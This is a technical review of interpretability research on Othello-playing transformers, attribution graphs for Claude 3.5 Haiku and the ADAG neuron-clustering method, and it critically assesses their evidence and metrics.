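A tree may fit a neuron poorly because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) therefore fitted trees to the features of transcoders and sparse autoencoders. The network was smaller, with six layers, and was trained on a 6 × 6 board. The trees could use about 700 tests, including some on the number of legal moves and the direction of flips, and could have up to ten levels.

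Many features in the first layer have very simple rules. One sparse autoencoder feature is active until somebody plays on square 8, and a single question predicts this perfectly. Zhang emphasizes that the share of features with an F1 above 0.99 falls with depth, but the trend looks different with a lower threshold. The table shows the shares at both thresholds for the transcoders, with the second column calculated from Zhang's counts.

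| Layer | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

At 0.90, the share recovers in the last two layers. Zhang warns that most of the trees behind the 70.8% are too deep and complex for a person to understand.

Zhang also argues that sparse features overcome a limit that superposition places on trees for neurons, since Singh and colleagues reached an R² of only about 0.8. This comparison is shaky because F1, unlike R², ignores errors in how strongly a neuron or feature responds, and because Zhang's trees had more questions and more levels.

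As with arithmetic neurons, the share of neurons that get a good description depends on the concepts available for describing them. Zhang estimates that 13% to 20% of features lack suitable questions. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* reports sparse autoencoder features related to tile stability, a concept absent from the 320 questions that Singh and colleagues used.

### Reading the board from the activations

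The earlier and better-known claim about OthelloGPT is that it has a "world model" of the board. The main evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that use the network's activations to predict something about the input, in this case the contents of each square. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer.

Singh and colleagues recount that the first linear probes, which tried to distinguish black, white and empty squares, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Small neural networks used as probes had error rates as low as 1.7% to 4.6% in deeper layers. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* argues that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This change raised accuracy above 99% from the end of layer 4. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours"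 on white's, so a single weighted sum for "black" cannot work on both players' turns.

Researchers also edited the activations along the probe's directions, for example to change one disc from "yours" to "mine". The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves legal on the edited board. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the board state than the probe's accuracy is, because a probe could pick up information that the network never uses.

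There also seems to be only one copy of the board that a linear probe can read. Singh and colleagues trained a probe at the end of layer 5 that was 99.4% accurate. When they removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, it was 33% accurate, no better than chance.

High accuracy can still be misleading if the board is easy to guess from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier does if it knows who placed each disc, and when, but never simulates a flip. It got about 80% of squares right. Garg used this as a floor and calculated how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

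(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap. This result supports the claim that OthelloGPT keeps track of flips, but gives little information about how. Garg notes that the floor would be higher if it approximated flips with heuristics. The neuron studies claim to have found approximate rules of this kind.

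### Whether the two accounts conflict

A probe shows that the board is present at an intermediate stage of the computation. The neuron rules describe how the network arrives at that board and how it gets from there to the legal moves. The two accounts are compatible, and Singh and colleagues linked them directly by fitting decision trees to the probe's readings instead of the true board. These trees performed about as well.

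Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of a world model. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term for an internal representation from which the game state can be reconstructed. By this definition, a bag of heuristics can produce a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. For Othello, this would mean that the network's internal board changes with each move as the real board does. A rule that sometimes gets C4 wrong does not meet this standard, at least until later layers correct the error.

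Chawla and colleagues also provide evidence that the representation of the board is separate from the rules that update it. They trained single networks on pairs of games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping. Edits based on a probe for one game worked nearly as well in the other game. However, they edited all eight layers at once, which they caution may be more intervention than necessary.

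In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to the world-model account. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on small sets of these examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board. On this test, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and a previously untrained one scored 0.708.

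Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the board itself, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. They take this as a sign that the networks rely on heuristics and cite the 2024 investigation in support.

These results are compatible with the probe results. A network can represent the board accurately alongside other information, such as the order of the moves, and further training may use either. The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained were also less accurate, and their top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. But the findings are evidence against the idea that a network that has learned to predict legal moves will naturally build on the board when it learns any new task.

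The remaining disagreement is whether OthelloGPT has a compact method or just a long list of rules. Finding many rules doesn't settle this. The obvious way to find the current board is to replay up to 60 moves in order, but with only eight layers, the network must do many checks in parallel. All 1,036 patterns for legal moves also follow from one short definition, so neurons that cover most of them could be parts of a systematic method.

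The case for a bag of heuristics is stronger for the rules that update the board. The rule about A4 can be wrong, and the 2024 investigation found that it does not carry over to equivalent positions elsewhere on the board. But if-then rules are probably not the whole mechanism. Singh and colleagues point to other work that found circuits for passing on changes of ownership from move to move, which do not follow such rules. Checking whether OthelloGPT's rare illegal predictions occur where its known rules misfire would further test the heuristic account.

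### What a known board makes possible

Few of these experiments would work as well with ordinary text. In Othello, researchers can list every pattern that makes a move legal, find positions with one pattern but not another, and count the cases that a rule misses or wrongly includes. After researchers edit the network's internal board, the rules of the game determine which moves the network should predict. The moves also determine the board, so Garg knew that a perfect probe would score exactly 1. Garg had to assume this maximum for language-model probes that predict whether a statement is true or where a place is.

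Knowing the state of the board does not reveal how the network computes its moves. Singh and colleagues offer their list of neurons and rules as a ground truth for testing other interpretability methods, but the rules are approximations, limited to four questions and to concepts that the team chose. If another method gives a different account of a neuron, that account may be the correct one.

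## Grouping features by hand in attribution graphs

The rules for arithmetic and Othello neurons describe when each neuron responds and which outputs it favors, but they give little information about how one neuron's output feeds into another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, presents a method for tracing such connections. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to one output and how they influenced each other. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Even a simplified graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers sort them by hand into labeled groups called supernodes.

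### Replacing neurons with features

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer L's output is

ŷ(L) = W(1→L)·a(1) + W(2→L)·a(2) + … + W(L→L)·a(L)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features in layer k, and W(k→L) contains the vectors that these features write to layer L.

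This design does some of the grouping before a person sorts any features. It shortens the graphs because models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter version is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the model works if the model really does pass the information along step by step.

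A replacement model uses the features in place of the original model's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model. It chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

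To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that it reproduces the original model's output exactly. At each layer and token, they add an error node, a fixed vector equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the replacement model's approximation of it. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and the numbers by which the model rescales its residual stream. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

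### Edges and pruning

The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. With the attention patterns and rescaling frozen, every route from one feature to another consists only of multiplications by fixed numbers and additions. The contribution of feature s to the input of feature t is then

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

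An edge's weight is the sum of the effects along all paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its total input, which must exceed a threshold for the feature to be active. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an answer cannot be traced back past them.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influences are the entries of

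B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges.

Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, which is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors, weighted by each node's influence. Input from pruned nodes counts as error. The table shows the trade-off for one prompt that asks for an acronym.

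| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. One example graph had a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61.

### Merging features into supernodes

To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages of text that activate it most, the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers, and its neighbors in the graph. The researcher then merges features that have the same role on the prompt. For example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter matters for the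 acronym and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

There is no fixed rule for grouping features. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that respond to similar text, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to make about the mechanism. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

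Grouping features by hand leaves a lot of room for judgment. In an attribution graph of a model answering which sport Michael Jordan plays, one supernode combines features for his name with features for other celebrities. It also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". Including this feature is defensible because it was active on his name and contributed to the answer, but the supernode's label describes only part of what the feature does.

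The strength of the edge from supernode S to supernode T is a weighted average:

edge from S to T = Σₜ eₜ · (Σₛ A′ₜₛ) / Σₜ eₜ

Here t runs over the features in T and s over those in S. A′ₜₛ is the share of t's input that comes from s, and eₜ is the share that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets 80% of its input from outside T, including 60% from S. The second gets 20% from outside T, including 10% from S, and the first feature supplies the rest. The edge is then (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, whereas a simple average would give 0.35. With this weighting, features that mostly repeat a signal within the group dilute the edge less. The strength of an arrow in the final diagram therefore depends partly on where the researcher drew the group boundaries.

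### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to look for that intermediate step.

Several features related to capitals. Four responded most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another was also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and another on words for "capital" in many languages. The researchers merged these and a few others into a "capital" supernode, and made similar groups for "Dallas" and "Texas". One of the Texas features responded to text about the state's laws and government, which are irrelevant to this prompt.

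In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". Both promote "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from Dallas features to Austin features, which form a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Another feature becomes active just before the word "Austin" and lowers its logit. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why these features are so common.

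The researchers chose the groups first, then tested them by inhibiting each one in the real model, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the Texas features, left "say a capital" mostly unchanged and led the model to name other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital" instead, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

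In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the features for one state with those for another. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features that played the same role as the Texas group. Back on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried other places, and some that are not US states required stronger activations, which suggests that their features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

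The swap is good evidence that these features represent which state is meant, since the model combined the new state with the unchanged request for a capital. It is weaker evidence for the exact route in the diagram, because the Texas features also have direct edges to the output. The California features may therefore have produced "Sacramento" largely without an intermediate "say Sacramento" group.

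Changes in other features are often even weaker evidence. During an intervention, the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects within that range agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's answer the most important test.

The strength of the interventions is another problem. Setting features to zero often had too little effect on the answer, so the researchers used negative values, which features never take in normal operation. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and they usually reported results for the layer range with the largest effect. Group size also affects the results. In the acronym example, the "say _A" group has one feature and the "say D_" group has six. Multiplying the activation of "say _A" by −1 barely changed the answer, while multiplying it by −5 had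 a visible effect. Because these tests change a whole group at once, they don't show whether each feature belongs in it.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

For addition, the researchers could label features much more accurately. They ran the model on "calc: a+b=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation at the "=" sign. These operand plots are like the heat maps Nikankin and colleagues drew for neurons. A regular grid, for example, indicates that the feature activates when the last digits of the operands meet some condition.

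Ameisen and colleagues used the plots to correct several labels. They had concluded from ordinary text that one feature responded to sums ending in 5, because when it was active, the next number usually ended in 5. Its operand plot showed that it responds only when one operand ends in 6 and the other in 9, so it stays inactive on 32 + 43, even though that sum also ends in 5. They note that these mistakes must be more common for vaguer concepts like refusal, where nobody can plot every possible input.

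For 36 + 59, the features form two main paths.

| Stage | Approximate path | Ones-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| One operand | Add a number near 57 | Add a number ending in 9 |
| Both operands | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two results then activate features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The diagram has no separate step for carrying the 1. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so Claude's description does not match the mechanism they found.

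The middle stage works like a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason for it. Suppose that a feature receives one contribution from each operand and simply adds them. Then its inputs satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active whenever its input is positive, and it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, at least one of the inputs on the right must also be positive. A feature for "the sum is 5" would thus respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular combinations of operands and then, in a later layer, merging the combinations with the same result.

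To test whether the paths are separate, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited features on each one. Inhibiting the features for "near 30" and "near 59" weakened the rest of the approximate path but not the ones-digit path. Inhibiting the feature for a final 6 weakened the ones-digit path but not the approximate path, and the model answered 98. The tens digit is still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. But inhibiting the feature for a final 9 produced 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers. The diagram correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always the new value.

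Predictions from the labels were more precise in a very different context, citations of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for 6 + 9 is active there when the model has to predict that volume 36 appeared in 1995. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as the labels imply. The 6 + 9 feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model must add about 39 minutes to a start at minute 6. Its label therefore applies beyond "calc:" prompts.

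Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described, but they add connections between the rules and call this a "graph of heuristics". To look beyond the prompt 36 + 59, they calculated the direct weights between features, which are the same on every prompt. Features for a sum ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. The team could read these weights only by restricting the analysis to features active on addition problems. Across all features, many of the largest weights connect features that never seem to be active together, so those weights probably have no effect.

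### How much the diagrams explain

The published examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in these cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

The completeness scores apply to the graphs before anyone merges features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behavior the final diagrams reproduce, because these leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The Dallas and addition diagrams therefore have no faithfulness score to compare with the 0.96 for arithmetic components in Llama3-8B. Ameisen and colleagues also did not measure how coherent the groups are,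 but readers can inspect the features and judge for themselves.

The team tested the underlying graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which features affect which others. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement model and the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the errors grew considerably over later layers, which makes predictions less reliable for diagrams with several steps.

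Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also can't show why the model moved information from one token to another, only that it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and to features on the tokens that follow it, but omits the key step of recognizing 1945 as correct. In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" appear to act on the features for "large" by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, so the graph misses this connection too.

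Finally, each graph describes a single prompt, and the members of a supernode can change from one prompt to the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and features tended to be narrower in larger transcoders. When the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Giving groups the same name in different graphs does not establish that the mechanism is the same.

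### Graphs built by other teams

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets others build these graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user enters a prompt and chooses how much influence to keep when pruning the graph. In a visual interface, the user can then pin important nodes, merge them into supernodes and write labels. The web address of the finished diagram records the groups, so others can open it and run interventions on the same features.

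Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets people use the same tools without programming. In August 2025, it added steering for whole supernodes. Lin (2025) demonstrates this with the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Inhibiting the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas", and inhibiting the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento". Lin calls such results strong evidence for the proposed circuit but not proof.

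The same month, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations reviewed the work so far in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They reported that several teams had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the Dallas prompt again activated Texas features before Austin features, and there were also shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave better graphs than ordinary transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. In many other graphs, error nodes kept the researchers from tracing the important circuits.

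According to the review, it is also unclear whether the many narrow rules in these graphs all exist in the model. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The model may really combine these partial rules, or the transcoder may have split a simpler mechanism into pieces. The same uncertainty applies to addition. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, but attribution graphs show lookup tables instead. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain that training rewards transcoders for preserving information, not geometry, so transcoders can "shatter" a smooth structure into separate features. They also describe the graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many prompts to see a general procedure for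 x + y.

Researchers have made some progress on attention. An attention head compares information at two positions to determine where it attends, so researchers can in principle attribute the result to pairs of features, one at each position. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this but warned that the number of pairs grows very quickly. Hanna and colleagues cite later work from 2025 that adds sparse autoencoders for attention or the residual stream. In April 2026, Neuronpedia introduced graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that combine LORSA, a sparse replacement for attention layers, with a way to trace why a head attends to a particular token.

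## Clustering neurons by what drives them and what they change

ADAG, a system from April 2026, automates the grouping and labeling that researchers had done by hand in attribution graphs. It uses the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, and groups two neurons together if the same words in the prompt activate them and they push the model towards the same answers. Language models then write the labels.

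### Graphs made of neurons

The tracing method comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The same four researchers later built ADAG. They argue that neurons got a bad reputation partly because earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP block, where all the neurons' contributions are already mixed. On a test of whether a model picks "have" or "has" after a phrase like "The secretaries near the cars", circuits built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. With a better way of scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which made the circuits about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons are exact parts of the model, so the graphs need no error nodes.

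The scoring method freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream, as Ameisen and colleagues did. Each of Llama's neurons multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. With the rest of the neuron frozen, doubling its input quadruples its activation, so multiplying the input by the gradient counts each contribution twice. The method therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication.

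Arora and colleagues tried this on the Dallas question with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 in the graph and sorted them by hand into six groups, which matched the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, although the researchers chose a separate strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times its normal activation. They left the other 234 neurons ungrouped and wrote that circuits were still too large to read without a principled way to cluster neurons.

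### Two profiles for each neuron

ADAG describes each neuron with two lists of numbers, which the team calls attribution profiles. The input profile has one number for each token in the prompt:

attribution of token s to neuron i = Σ_d e_sd · (∂aᵢ/∂e_sd)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, e_sd is entry d of the vector for token s, and the derivative measures how much the activation changes when that entry changes slightly. The output profile has one number for each possible answer:

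contribution of neuron i to answer k = aᵢ · (∂zₖ/∂aᵢ)

where zₖ is the logit of answer k. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and "Dallas" accounts for 1.5 of it and "capital" for 0.5. If the logit of "Austin" rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the neuron contributes 0.6 to "Austin". Its input profile is then (1.5, 0.5) for the two words, and its output profile has 0.6 in the place for "Austin".

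Nikankin and colleagues matched neurons to rules that also concern inputs and outputs, but a person had to list the rules first. The profiles don't need such a list and apply to any kind of prompt.

However, the input profiles cover only a minority of what drives a late neuron. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to the marker that opens every text, which the team leaves out of the profiles. The team suspects that this is a side effect of how attention works, since many attention heads attend to the first position by default.

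### From similarities to groups

For each pair of neurons, ADAG calculates how similar their input profiles are and how similar their output profiles are, then combines the two scores. A simple average can group neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects, such as one that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it. On a scale where exact opposites get 0, such a pair might have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0. The average is 0.45, which is high enough to put them in the same group. Such a group is hard to label, and its members' effects partly cancel out when researchers remove or amplify the whole group.

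ADAG uses the harmonic mean instead:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

where p is the input similarity and q the output similarity. If either is 0, the result is 0. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the average would be 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Two neurons must therefore be alike in both respects to count as similar.

Spectral clustering turns the table of similarities into groups. Imagine giving every neuron i a number xᵢ so as to make this sum small:

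Σ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where Aᵢⱼ is the similarity of neurons i and j. Neurons that are very similar must get nearly the same number, while dissimilar neurons can get very different ones. Giving every neuron the same number would be a trivial solution, so the algorithm looks for several other solutions that differ from one another. (They are eigenvectors of a matrix made from the similarities.) Each neuron's numbers from these solutions serve as its coordinates, and an ordinary clustering method, usually k-means, groups the neurons that lie close together.

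The algorithm cannot determine the number of groups, so the team set it by hand, to 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition.

With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs of neurons within a group had opposite effects, compared with 14.4% when the team used k-means. This is a clear improvement, though the harmonic mean was designed to keep such pairs apart, so the figure mainly confirms that it works as intended. Another measure is less flattering. The silhouette score of a neuron is

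(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the members of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means that the neuron lies on a border. The scores ranged from only 0.07 to 0.19. At 0.1, a neuron is just 10% closer to its own group than to the next one. The neurons don't fall into natural clumps, so a different number of groups or a slightly different similarity measure could move many of them.

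### Scoring a description by what it predicts

One language model, the explainer, describes what drives each group and what the group changes. For the first description, it receives prompts with the tokens that drive the group highlighted. For the second, it receives possible answers with scores from −10 (strongly suppressed) to 10 (strongly promoted). In the original 2023 version of this method, which EleutherAI summarizes, the explainer received a plain list of tokens with the neuron's activation next to each one.

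A second model, the simulator, then predicts the numbers from the description alone. The closer its predictions are to the real values, the higher the description's score. ADAG generates 20 descriptions and keeps the best. Finally, a language model condenses the input and output descriptions into a label of one to three words and writes "not[…]" around the label if the group suppresses something.

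The team compared the explainer with a human expert on eight groups that people had made by hand for the Dallas question. The expert saw the same examples as the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions.

| Average score | What drives the group | What the group changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| Language model | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The comparison favors the language model, because ADAG selected the best of the model's 20 attempts using the same score that appears in the table. Increasing the number of attempts from five to 20 improved the scores substantially. The expert may also have written descriptions that a person would find clear but the simulator used poorly. Even so, the language model did not do better on the input side, and for the "say Austin" group it scored 0.437 against the expert's 0.665.

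Some descriptions of automatically made groups are poor. The input description for the "Dallas Texas" group mentions "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach, and another description begins with a nonsense word. Labels are also unstable. Group 13 is labeled "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list of results and "Ohio Oklahoma" in another.

### Removing groups on questions about capitals

The team ran ADAG on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", then set the neurons in one group at a time to zero. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered this to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Since "Oklahoma" is presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", the model was still naming capitals but was less sure of the state, which fits the group's label. Removing the "capital city first token" group made the model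 answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, which also fits that group's label.

Of the 25 groups that the team tested on this question, 22 made little difference, leaving "Austin" at 94% or higher. Repeating the same steps on two other questions, about California and Georgia, shows which effects are general. Llama gets the Georgia question wrong by default, answering "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta".

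| Group removed | Texas question | California question | Georgia question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with no visible effect | Austin, about 96% | Sacramento, about 93% | Georgia, about 63% |
| Capital city first token | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
| The group named after the city and state | Austin, 52.7% | Sacramento, 89.1% | Georgia, 75.8% |
| State name bias | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |

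The "capital city first token" group has the same role in all three cases. Removing "state name bias" corrects the model's mistake on the Georgia question, as its label suggests, but lowers the right answer's score on the California question. The group for Los Angeles and California matters much less than its Texas counterpart. The model may also get from Los Angeles to California in other ways, or the clustering may have put some of the relevant neurons in other groups.

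The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model with about four times as many parameters. The circuit was cleaner, and the important groups had larger effects. Removing "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%, and the model shifted to the beginnings of other names, such as "Sac". Removing a group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut the probability of "Austin" to 1.0%. The team describes this group as a general one for capitals, so its label is misleadingly narrow. Removing any of the other 14 groups left the probability of "Austin" above 99%.

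In another experiment, changing the activity of some groups altered how often Llama gave harmful medical advice.

### Ten thousand sums in 256 groups

Addition is a harder test for ADAG because many neurons each contribute a little. It is also an independent check on the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues described, since ADAG does not start from their list of types.

The team traced Llama's circuits for 10,000 two-digit sums, which took about six hours on four graphics processors, and sorted the neurons into 256 groups. Maps of these groups look much like the earlier heat maps for single neurons. A group labeled "sums near 42" is active mostly when the sum is around 40 or 140, and "correct even operand sums" is active when the sum is even. Other groups are labeled by the first operand's range or final digit, such as "first operand 37-42" and "first operand X4". The team concludes that the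 clusters recover the known bag of heuristics without supervision.

This is encouraging, but the team did not measure how many of the 256 groups match a known heuristic. The evidence from 18 + 24, the only sum for which the team published a full circuit, is mixed. The team lists steering results for 57 groups. Ten have labels that describe no pattern, such as "correct diverse addition", "correct arithmetic" and "not[correct sums]", which appears four times. Other labels don't seem to apply to the problem, including "first operand 86" and "sums equaling 123". These groups might respond weakly to many sums, and the label might cover only the strongest response. Some could be active because their activity repeats at regular intervals. For example, if a group labeled "sums near 142" has activity that repeats every 100, it should also be active for 42.

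The team then set each group's activity to zero and, in a separate run, doubled it. In all 114 runs, 42 remained the top answer. In the many runs with no visible effect, 42 had a probability of about 92% and 18 had most of the rest, because the model has a slight tendency to repeat the first operand. The table shows some of the larger effects, along with the group whose label fits the answer best.

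| Group | 42 when removed | 42 when doubled | Main change among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct large addition | 70.3% | 98.8% | Removed: 18 rises to 29.3% |
| Correct even sums | 74.2% | 93.0% | Removed: 40 rises to 7.8% |
| First operand echo | 75.4% | 99.6% | Removed: 18 rises to 24.4% |
| Correct even operand sums | 81.2% | 93.0% | Removed: 41 rises to 2.8% and 43 to 1.5% |
| Sums near 42 | 93.8% | 89.1% | Doubled: 18 rises to 10.6% |
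| Ones digit 5 bias | 98.0% | 75.0% | Doubled: 18 rises to 24.4% |

Only some labels predict these changes. Removing "correct even operand sums" raises the probability of the odd neighbors of 42, as losing a rule for even sums should. But removing "correct even sums" raises the probability of 40, which is also even. "First operand echo" should promote 18, yet removing it more than triples the probability of 18. Doubling "ones digit 5 bias" does not visibly raise the probability of any answer that ends in 5, and "sums near 42" hardly affects the answer 42.

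### Why no single group changes the answer

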